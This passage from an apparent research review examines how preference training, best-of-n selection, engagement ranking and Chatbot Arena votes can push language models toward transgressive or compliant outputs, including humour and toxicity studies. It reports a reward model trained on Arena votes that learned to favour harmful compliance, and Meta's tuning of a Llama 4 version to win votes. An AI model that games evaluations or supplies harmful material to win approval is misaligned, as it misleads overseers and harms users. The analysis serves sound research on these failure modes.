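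Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training on pairwise choices ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the alternatives. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it tends to give extreme reactions less weight than an average of people's satisfaction would. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less, even though a minority loses much more than the majority gains. But they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving strong feelings more weight isn't always better.

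Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average satisfaction and the average that such training methods achieve. Even with unlimited voters, if each casts only one vote, every method falls short in some populations. For standard reinforcement learning from human feedback with a limit on KL divergence, the ratio can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose the option they prefer, because more consistent votes reveal less about strength of feeling. The same problem affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which combine votes from people with different tastes into one score. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real voters come close to these worst cases.

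### How selection magnifies a weak link

A weak correlation between predicted approval and edginess can change what a system publishes when it uses best-of-n sampling. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are edgy enough to count as transgressive, and that the correlation is 0.1, which means edginess explains only 1% of the variation in predicted approval.

A correlation of 0.1 is roughly what the Twitter experiment's data show for anger. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) compared the number of likes on each tweet with how angry its author seemed to the reader. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed. For non-political tweets it was only 0.05 and 0.004, so even this weak link comes partly from political tweets. Angry tweets are often not transgressive, so the calculation assumes a correlation of 0.1 for transgression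 rather than using a measured one.

If approval and edginess both follow bell curves, the best of four outputs scores about 1.03 standard deviations above average for approval. With a correlation of 0.1, it will be about 0.10 standard deviations edgier than average, which raises the share of outputs over the line from 5% to about 6%. The best of 100 scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average for approval, which raises the share to about 8%. At that rate, a service that publishes a million outputs a day would publish about 30,000 more transgressive ones each day than it would at 5%.

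The strength of the link matters more than the number of candidates. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 11% with best-of-4 and 33% with best-of-100. At −0.1, best-of-100 cuts the share to about 3%. The earlier example, in which best-of-16 raised the share of crude jokes from 10% to 81%, assumed the strongest possible link, with every crude joke scoring above every clean one.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. To derive this limit, suppose all possible outputs are ranked by predicted approval from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as an ordinary output to fall at position u, because all the other candidates must rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the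 winner of n draws, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The limit is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 3.6 for best-of-100.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n diverges from it by at most log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to repeat an output in n attempts, as with long texts and moderate n. They also showed that the selected output beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for best-of-4 and 99% for best-of-100. When outputs rarely repeat or tie, the win rate comes close to these limits, so going from 4 candidates to 100 adds about 19 percentage points.

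Two models with the same KL divergence could have very different tones. A small divergence can accompany a large change in tone, as in the crude-joke example. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6, but moving the transgressive share from 5% to 8% requires only about 0.01, so nearly all of the 3.6 reflects other qualities that the score rewards. A method that targeted transgression alone could make every output transgressive with a smaller divergence of log 20, about 3.0.

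### Impulses and considered wishes

So far, each person has had a single reaction to each item. But people also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

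In their model, a visitor to a platform has an impulsive self and a considered self, and looks at one item after another. Four numbers describe the visit:

- p, which they call moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the visitor carries on automatically.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while its interest lasts.
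- W is the value of whatever else the visitor could have done in the time one item takes.

The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net benefit to the considered self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each equation covers the part of the visit the considered self wants, and the second covers the extra time the impulsive self stays.

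If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a visitor to a platform with no moreishness (p = 0) views 2 items on average and gains 2 units of benefit. If p rises to 0.5, the visitor views 3 items and gains 1 unit. At p = 2/3, the visitor views 4 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, the considered self expects to lose from the visit and stays away, so viewing drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". A platform that tracked only viewing would have seen it rise steadily until the visitor left.

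The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but goes wrong because it treats their behaviour as a record of their wishes. Engagement is not always misleading, though. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement serves users nearly as well as maximizing their benefit.

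Kleinberg and colleagues' model contains no variable for transgression. It applies to insults and gore only to the extent that they keep users consuming on impulse. The field experiment that hid toxic posts suggests that some of this content does, since users with filtered feeds spent less time on the platforms. Celebrity gossip can have the same effect, so engagement can rise in ways that leave users worse off without the content becoming more offensive.

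A platform that understands all this may still have a reason to show harmful content. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) find that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users if it keeps them there longer. Paid subscriptions remove this incentive because harm lowers what people will pay, assuming users don't join mainly because others have. Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the model in *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), users who leave a dominant platform can end up worse off because their move leads platforms to show more harmful content.

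### Creators who compete for engagement

People who make content also respond to the count. Immorlica and colleagues model this as a game in which each creator chooses how much quality and how much cheap provocation to put into one item. In their Twitter example the provocation is offensiveness. A reader's benefit is

quality − offensiveness/tolerance + a baseline,

while engagement is simply quality + offensiveness. The platform shows the most engaging item that leaves the reader with a benefit of at least zero, and the creator of that item wins. A unit of offensiveness costs less to produce than a unit of quality.

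If the baseline and the reader's tolerance are both 1, an item with no quality and no offensiveness gives the reader a benefit of 1. A creator can add one unit of offensiveness before the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that, the creator must add a unit of quality for every further unit of offensiveness to keep the reader. The best-made items are therefore also the most offensive. If creators can add offensiveness without effort, competition drives the reader's benefit to zero. If the platform picked items at random instead, creators would have no reason to add quality or offensiveness, and the reader's benefit would stay at 1.

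That comparison assumes all readers have the same tolerance. In a related example about watch time, with two types of user, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking served users better than random selection in some cases and worse in others.

Their evidence for the link between quality and offensiveness is a weak correlation between likes and anger on Twitter, using likes as a proxy for quality. The same correlation would appear if people simply liked angry tweets, so it does little to confirm the model. The assumption that offensiveness takes less effort than quality is also less secure when the creator uses a generative model, which can write a polished paragraph almost as easily as an insult. Offensiveness would then save less effort, except where quality depends on slow work such as checking facts.

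Some creators also enjoy negative reactions. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models how people decide whether to post, and normally assumes that negative reactions discourage them. When toxic creators in the model value those reactions instead, they produce more toxic content. A dislike button, which would have made the edgy joke lose, can therefore encourage some authors if they can see the dislikes.

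### Where the assumptions fail

The 41% figure assumes that a person's reactions to the two jokes are independent. They may not be, since someone in a good mood may enjoy both. But whatever the correlation, positive or negative, the edgy joke's share of the vote stays between 31% and 43%, so the plain joke still wins.

People's influence on one another matters more. Early likes bring an item more viewers, and a feed may send it to the people most likely to enjoy it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studied this feedback in a simulated news ranking, using click behaviour estimated from data. Both rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking pushed the audience towards the extremes. The study measured extremism by the clicked articles' distance from the political centre, but an article far from the centre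 can still be polite.

The result also depends on who chooses to vote. In the worked example, the edgy joke lost when dislikes were counted because everyone who hated it pressed the dislike button. If three-quarters of the people who would have pressed the button leave the page instead, the edgy joke's net score rises from −12 to about +5, while the plain joke's rises only to about +2. A community that has already driven away the people its jokes offend will vote for those jokes under any counting rule.

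Finally, the model treats reactions as fixed, but audiences tire of shock. If repetition narrows the spread of reactions to the edgy joke from 2 to 1.25 without changing their average, the joke's like rate at the strict threshold falls from 10.6% to 2.3%, the same as the plain joke's. The decline in Upworthy's click-through rates may reflect this kind of fatigue. Creators may then give up on shock or try something more extreme to restore the old reaction.

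## What people vote for when they compare chatbot answers

A vote between two chatbot answers is better evidence of approval than a click, because the voter can read both answers before choosing. The best-known public collection of such votes comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a free website that opened in April 2023.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any request they like and see answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one, or press "tie" or "both are bad", and then learn which models wrote the answers. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking that scores each model rather than each answer. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, put the total at two million by that October, and mention that Google's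 chief scientist cited a high Arena ranking as evidence of a successful release.

Voters on Arena judge answers to their own requests. Someone who asks for a filthy limerick votes on which limerick is better, and people who would be offended never see it. So votes on provocative answers come largely from people who wanted something provocative or wanted to see whether a model would produce it.

### What predicts a vote

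In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features of an answer that predict votes, without choosing the features in advance. They studied seven preference datasets, including Arena's, and left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems.

They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from a few features. The network for each collection had 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which the feature was strong. They then used another model to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs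 fitted the description better. If those judgments didn't match the feature's values, they discarded the description.

Finally, they estimated how each feature relates to the votes:

P(A wins) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length),

where σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The feature is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does. The length term matters because refusals are usually short and voters often favour long answers.

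The table gives some results as changes in win rate. Each figure is an answer's win rate when it has the feature minus its win rate when its rival has it, at equal length and excluding ties. A change of −31 points means the answer with the feature gets about 34.5% of the votes and its rival 65.5%.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
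| Chatbot Arena | Contains no sexual or intimate description | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory language | +9 |
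| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 |

The AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant, and PKU-SafeRLHF was built for safety training. For PRISM, people talked to 21 models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data consists of human comments, with upvotes treated as choices.

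These crowds have different tastes. Arena's voters punish refusals, while the raters behind HH-RLHF punish models that comply with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues also had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each collection for the same features, and found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. A developer who mixes several collections, as is common, may be training on contradictory preferences.

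A few describable features capture most of what can be predicted about votes on Arena. Predictions based on those features alone achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. For HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, so those raters were also responding to things those features don't capture.

### What a reward model learns from the votes

Movva and colleagues then trained a small reward model on the Arena votes and evaluated it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of whether a reward model scores the best answer highest. Guessing would pick the best answer 25% of the time, but the model picked it only 8.9% of the time, which means it had learned to favour the wrong answers.

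The researchers next reversed the votes in the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as the winner. A new reward model trained after 1,000 reversals scored 46.2% on safety and about as well as before on everything else, including maths and following instructions. The two Arena releases they used contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of votes had caused most of the harm to the safety score.

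This experiment covers the second and third links of the chain, at least for a reward model, because the votes showed a preference for compliance and the model learned it. The team did not train a chatbot with the reward model. A chatbot trained that way might agree to more harmful requests and still be polite when answering harmless ones.

The same reversal changed the public ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. On this scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time and a 112-point lead about 66%. These shifts exaggerate how much refusals had lowered scores, because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, whereas deleting it would only remove the loss. Even so, a company that wants its model to rank higher on Arena has a reason to make it refuse less.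 The newer, higher-ranked models tended to lose the most points, which the researchers take as a sign that these models refuse less often.

Refusals may also influence which models people use. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a statistical model of Arena users' choices and found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones. This allows weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky requests.

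### A taste for transgression or a dislike of refusals

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, found what looks like a preference for toxic answers among Arena voters. When they sorted Arena's requests by subject, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 on one group of sensitive topics. They then used OpenAI's moderation classifier to find pairs in which exactly one answer was toxic. Across all of Arena, voters chose the toxic answer in such pairs 50.9% of the time. They either chose the toxic answer or declared a tie 72% of the time.

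The toxic answer won 50.9% of the votes and the clean answer only 28%, with 21% ties. Excluding ties, the toxic answer won 64% of the time. For the sensitive topics, the two figures rose to 86.8% and 97.4%. Those percentages match 33 and 37 comparisons out of 38, so they may rest on a very small sample.

This is still weak evidence that people enjoy toxicity, because many of the requests asked for it and the non-toxic answer was often a refusal. The classifier flagged 19.5% of the requests on the sensitive topics as toxic, against 4.7% across the site, and it is known to miss many cases. In one example from Movva and colleagues, a user requested an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the interview, with some coy remarks about difficult choices, and the other refused. A voter could prefer the interview simply because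 it fulfilled the request.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, helps separate the two explanations by dividing refusals into ethical ones, which cite safety, law or propriety, and technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no access to today's gold price. Pasch labelled 3,500 Arena answers by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. Overall, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

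A technical refusal, in which a model says it can't do the task, doesn't normally withhold anything forbidden, so voters must dislike it for some other reason, most obviously because it leaves the task undone. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the answers, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the win rate by 21 points and an ethical one by about 37. The penalty for a technical refusal is therefore more than half the penalty for an ethical one. The extra 16 points for ethical refusals could reflect a taste for forbidden material, but they could equally reflect annoyance at being lectured. Technical refusals may also compete against weaker answers. If a user asks for the current gold price, for example, the other model probably can't look it up either and may have guessed.

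Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request and 7% when it didn't. If voters mainly wanted forbidden content, refusals should have done worst when the request was plainly harmful. The unflagged requests, 70% of the total, included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These raw rates don't account for how often both models refused. That is more likely when a request is plainly harmful, and it gives each refusal a better chance of winning.

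The subject of the request seems to matter too. Refusals won 17% of the time on requests flagged for hate and 15% on illegal activity, but only 5% on sex or violence. The hate and sex categories contain only about 40 refusals each, but the pattern suggests that voters accept a refusal to write hateful material more readily than a refusal to write a violent scene.

Experiments outside Arena also suggest that people dislike refusals in general. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied when a model refused to answer than when it made up an answer (a hallucination). When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, so part of the problem is how models refuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The style of the response explained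 about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%.

Much of this research has the problem that people who make risky requests may behave differently whatever the model does. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which makes the same model sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer it. Kireyev compared conversations that began with nearly identical requests and checked whether the user wrote again. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation dataset analyzed, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

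Users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev compared similar requests, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. Continued engagement doesn't always mean that the user was satisfied, though. In one collection of conversations, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages after refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated or escalated the request.

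The result for sexual content is harder to explain as a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, about 9% of the data, and the 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual description did not change. Some Arena voters seem to prefer more explicit answers. But a model can decline without saying so, for instance by writing a chaste scene when asked for an erotic one, and a voter may mark it down for ignoring the request. Another feature in the analysis, which the language model described as producing "explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", raised the win rate by only one point. That increase seems too small if voters strongly penalize both refusing and avoiding sex. Short descriptions capture these features imperfectly, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

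Arena can't settle whether people prefer transgressive answers, because votes reveal preferences only about things that differ between the answers. If neither chatbot insults a person who asks for help with a cover letter, the vote can't show whether that person would have preferred an insulting answer. The researchers could reliably describe 22 Arena features, and none of them concerns insults or hostility towards a group. HH-RLHF offers more direct evidence because its answers did differ in profanity, and the answer without profanity had a 14-point advantage. PRISM's participants wanted substantive answers on contentious subjects and also preferred neutral language, so people can evidently dislike evasive answers without wanting provocative ones.

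This evidence suggests that voters mostly reward a model for doing what they asked, including when they asked for something transgressive. Developers still have reason to worry, because a model that learns to supply harmful material on request has become more transgressive. But these votes show little sign that people want chatbots to be offensive unprompted.

### Who votes

Arena's 90,000 early voters cast 2.7 votes each on average, whereas 143 people produced all of HH-RLHF, at roughly 2,400 conversations each. The Arena crowd is far larger, but its members went looking for a site to try out chatbots. Kireyev says the users of such research sites skew towards enthusiasts and testers, and warns against applying results from them to consumer products. Testers may send a shocking request just to see what happens, and then vote for the model that complied.

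The HH-RLHF raters don't represent the public either. They were helping to build a harmless assistant, so their dislike of harmful compliance may reflect the task more than their own taste. The same person might reject a violent story as a paid rater and vote for one on Arena. Since the people, the requests and the purpose all differ between the two datasets, nobody can tell from the votes how much each contributes to the disagreement.

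Even users of the same chatbot can react differently to refusals. Kireyev found that further messages dropped by 7.6 points after GPT-4o refused a request in ordinary conversations, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests. One possible reason is that people who often make risky requests expect refusals and try again.

Arena also gives its voters little reason to be careful, and Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has studied what motivates these voters. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones in a simulation, two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking. But random voting is unlikely to have created the penalty for refusals, because it pulls every result towards an even split. If a tenth of the votes were random, a true penalty of 34 points would show up as about 31.

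Conscientious voters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their highest score was 0.27, and several were below zero. A platform therefore can't identify careless voters just by looking for disagreement with the majority.

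Most requests on Arena are harmless. Chiang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 3% of them. That small share can still affect the ranking because voters so heavily favor an answer over a refusal. If two models are otherwise equally good, the one that refuses less often ranks higher.

### The pull towards the familiar

Annotators favor conventional text, even between equally correct answers, which pulls models away from transgressive content. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar wording because it is easier to read. They measured familiarity as the probability that a language model without preference training assigned to each answer.

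They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true value + α × log(starting probability),

where α measures how strongly people favour typical text. This changes the ideal solution under a KL penalty in one way: the starting probability now has the exponent 1 + α/β. If α is above zero, training makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer, even when all of them are equally good.

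In the opening section's example, a one-point advantage raised the share of crude jokes from 10% to 23% when β was 1. If the model can produce only one crude joke and one clean one, and α is 0.5, the crude joke's share instead falls to 9%. A modest preference for the familiar can therefore cancel out a real preference for the crude joke. But if the model already produced the crude joke 90% of the time, typicality bias would raise that share further.

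Other preference data also suggests that people favor typical answers. In Community Alignment, one of the datasets Movva and colleagues studied, people chose among four answers written to express different values. Answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices had a 17-point advantage, while those that made unconventional recommendations had a 7-point disadvantage. Typicality may not fully explain this, since cautious answers can also be more useful, and attitudes towards caution varied by country.

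### A model tuned for the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta showed what a company can gain by tuning a model for Arena. When it launched Llama 4, it announced that Maverick, one of the new models, had scored 1,417 on the site, putting it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score came from an experimental version optimized for conversation, not the version it had released for people to download.

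LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. It also published more than 2,000 contests so that people could read the answers. The experimental model wrote long, chatty, enthusiastic replies with plenty of emojis, often to simple questions. The downloadable version was much plainer, and came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking.

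The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the thirty-place gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Maverick's five-place fall in the relabelling test doesn't show that Meta had tuned it to comply with harmful requests either, because any model that refused less than its rivals would have lost ground. Meta had every reason to please Arena's voters, and readers noticed that the resulting model was friendly, long-winded and used too many emojis. The published answers gave little sign that it had become cruder or more hostile.

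## Jokes: whether funnier means more offensive

Most chatbot answers are polite, so votes between them are weak evidence of whether people enjoy offence. Jokes are a clearer test because many of them work by breaking a norm. Voters on both Reddit and Arena somewhat favour joking answers, so a model optimized for laughs could become more offensive without anyone asking for it. How far this would go depends on why people laugh, which the main theories of humour explain differently.

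### What theories of humour predict

According to incongruity theory, people laugh when something clashes with what they expected. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes psychologist Jerry Suls's 1972 version, in which the listener first notices that the punchline doesn't fit the setup, then finds a rule that makes it fit. For example, a patient says "I broke my arm in two places" and the doctor replies "Then stop going to those places." The reply makes no sense as medical advice until the listener sees that "places" can mean locations as well as parts of the arm.

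That joke insults nobody, and under this theory being clean doesn't make it less funny. Offence can still help indirectly, because a taboo word is unexpected and a stereotype gives the listener a ready-made rule for resolving the clash. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a model's punchline that plays on two meanings of "bar", a standard and a pub, and relies on the stereotype that Irish people drink. But a harmless pun can also set up and resolve a clash, so incongruity theory gives no reason to expect the best-liked joke to be offensive.

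Benign-violation theory gives norm-breaking a larger role. *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010) proposes that people are amused when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. In the paper's first experiment, 66 people read four short scenarios, each in a norm-breaking version and a control version. In one, a father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his father's ashes, and after the father dies, the son either snorts or buries them. On average, 44% of participants reported laughing at the norm-breaking versions and 5% at the controls.

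The funniest of the four scenarios was also the mildest. A pork company that hires a rabbi as its spokesman made 62% of participants laugh, and only 21% thought it wrong. A bride's mother who pockets the bar staff's tips made the fewest participants laugh (32%), and the most thought it wrong (94%). The other two scenarios fell in between, and the funnier of them was again judged wrong less often. Four scenarios can't establish a rule, but the theory would predict this pattern if the worst violations no longer seem harmless.

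How harmless something seems also depends on the audience. In another of the experiments, 39 students read about a church that raffled off a large car to attract members. About two-thirds of both churchgoers and non-churchgoers were disgusted, but 92% of the non-churchgoers were also amused, compared with 62% of the churchgoers. In *You Must Be Joking!*, Kant and Norman (2019) add that the result should depend on the social distance between the teller, the listener and the subject of the joke.

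If the theory is right, a joke gets funnier as its violation gets worse, up to the point where the audience stops finding it harmless. A cautious chatbot probably starts well below that point, so training it on laughter would make it edgier only until it got there. A model that starts beyond that point would become milder. The violation needn't be offensive, since McGraw and Warren count a pun as a violation of the rules of language. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* notes that the limits of "benign" are hard to determine, which is the theory's weakness. If researchers call a violation benign only after people have laughed at it, no joke could disprove the theory.

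Human ratings of ordinary jokes don't suggest that offence helps much. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 121,622 American ratings of 6,918 humorous texts, mostly tweets. Funniness correlated at −0.13 with how offensive raters thought a text was in general and at −0.19 with how much it offended them personally. Among men, funniness had almost no correlation with general offensiveness. Women gave one joke about a gay bar 2.6 for humour and 0.85 for offence, while men gave it 1.6 and 2.4. Women were more offended and less amused than men by a joke about Japanese women's bodies. Funniness could still peak at moderate offence, because a rise followed by a fall can produce a weak overall correlation.

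### Jokes scored by predicted upvotes

Dogra and colleagues tested the link between humour and offence in jokes written by language models. They started with more than 540,000 jokes from the Reddit forum r/Jokes and used a classifier to find those containing stereotypes. They cut off the punchlines, discarded any setup that was itself stereotyped, and sampled 10,000 of the remaining setups. Six open models (three sizes of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B and two Mistral models) then wrote five punchlines for each setup, producing 300,000 jokes.

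To measure funniness, they trained a scorer on r/Jokes to predict log(upvotes + 1) from a joke's text. For each setup, they kept the highest-scoring of five punchlines (best-of-n sampling). They also had a language model classify each joke into one of three levels for stereotyping, toxicity and humour, with "hilarious" as the top level of humour.

| Measure of humour | None | Subtle or mild | Strong or severe |
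|---|---|---|---|
| Mean upvote score, by stereotyping | 0.834 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| Mean upvote score, by toxicity | 0.844 | 0.863 | 0.900 |
| Share the language model called hilarious, by stereotyping | 69% | 68% | 81% |
| Share the language model called hilarious, by toxicity | 62% | 91% | 83% |

The upvote score rises by about 7% from the lowest level of stereotyping or toxicity to the highest. Dogra and colleagues also report gains of around 20%, but for toxicity that figure comes from only one model, Mistral Small. Its mildly toxic jokes scored 20% higher than its clean ones, while its severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher. In three of the other models, mildly toxic jokes scored slightly below clean ones and severely toxic jokes scored highest. The upvote scores therefore don't consistently peak at moderate offence, although the language model's own humour ratings do.

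Across all the jokes, the language model's humour ratings correlated weakly with its toxicity ratings (0.21) and stereotyping ratings (0.10). Selecting jokes by a weakly correlated score can still raise the share that are toxic. The model rated 35% of the jokes as toxic. If a service chose the best of every five jokes by a score that had a 0.21 correlation with toxicity, and both the score and toxicity were normally distributed, that share would rise to about 44%.

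The researchers also told the models to speak like one of 50 famous comedians. The share of jokes rated toxic rose from 71% to 76% with a toxicity classifier, and from 35% to 39% with the language model. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comedians were known for edgy material. A request for a joke in the style of Lenny Bruce is a request for edginess, so this result shows that models follow such prompts and has little bearing on whether optimizing for approval makes jokes more offensive.

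Asking two of the models to complete the joke "without being offensive" reduced the share of stereotyped jokes from 61% to 52% for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model and from 61% to 44% for the smaller Mistral model, but reduced the share of toxic jokes by only one or two percentage points in each. Dogra and colleagues infer that for many setups the models have no likely way to be funny without being toxic. Alternatively, the toxicity ratings may depend on a joke's subject as well as how the subject is treated, so a harmless joke about religion could count as toxic.

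Under incongruity theory, stereotyped punchlines might score well because they are unexpected. To test this, the researchers measured surprisal, the average of −log(probability) over the words or parts of words in a punchline, using the model's own probabilities. As stereotyping increased, surprisal rose from 2.65 to 2.75 in the Llama and Mistral models but fell from 2.83 to 2.76 in the OLMo models. For OLMo, the stereotyped endings were if anything more predictable, as clichés tend to be.

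### How far the result can be trusted

The first reason for caution is that every setup came from a joke whose original punchline had produced a stereotype, so the finding that 55% of the models' completions were stereotyped doesn't apply to jokes in general. This choice of setups could also distort the comparison of scores. A setup written to lead up to an insult may have few good clean endings, and the clean completions would then score badly because they are weak jokes.

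The scorer predicts the preferences of one forum, and only roughly. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the actual upvote figures, so they explain about a quarter of the variation. Reddit's preferences can also be a poor guide to those of other audiences. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026), a predictor of Reddit preferences picked the winning joke 83% of the time on Reddit but 52% and 51% of the time with two other audiences, compared with 50% for guessing. Automated humour measures may also learn to associate humour with offence from their training data. *This joke is [MASK]* (2022) traced which training examples most influenced a humour classifier when it judged humorous texts. The ten most influential had an average offence score of 1.39, against 0.64 for the training data as a whole.

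The difference in scores is also small in practice. If the scores are natural logarithms, a rise from 0.834 to 0.891 takes a typical joke from about 1.3 predicted upvotes to 1.4; if they are base-10 logarithms, it takes the joke from about 5.8 to 6.8. Either way, going from no stereotype to a strong one adds at most about one predicted upvote.

The measures of toxicity are no more reliable. The classifier labelled about twice as many jokes toxic as the language model did. In a later part of the study, a language model labelled about 82% of serious news headlines toxic, probably because they covered unpleasant subjects such as crime and war. It may treat jokes the same way.

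Finally, Dogra and colleagues suggest that adding a stereotype raises the humour score. Their reason is that the models wrote several punchlines for each setup. But they kept only the best punchline for each setup before comparing scores, so the stereotyped and clean jokes come from different setups. Even punchlines for the same setup can differ in wit, so a causal test would need two versions of one punchline, with and without the stereotype.

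The scores for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model's jokes are another reason to doubt that stereotypes themselves raise the score. Jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780 and those with religious stereotypes 0.747, but jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it averaged 0.746. Jokes with racial stereotypes had the lowest average, 0.612, below jokes that mentioned no such group. The scorer seems to give higher scores to jokes on some subjects than on others, whether or not they insult anyone.

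### What human raters find funny

Dogra and colleagues also made a smaller comparison using human judgments. For an earlier study, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had turned serious headlines into satirical ones, and people had already marked each satirical headline as funny or not. For all three models, the funny headlines were more often stereotypical. The difference was largest for GPT-4, with 21% of its funny headlines stereotypical, against 9% of its unfunny ones.

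These percentages are based on only 82, 94 and 99 headlines. Combined, 25 of the 117 funny headlines (21%) were stereotyped, compared with 21 of the 158 unfunny ones (13%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirteen. Of the funny headlines, 85% were labelled toxic, compared with 84% of the unfunny ones. The link between toxicity and humour in the automated scores therefore nearly disappears when people judge the humour, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in so few headlines.

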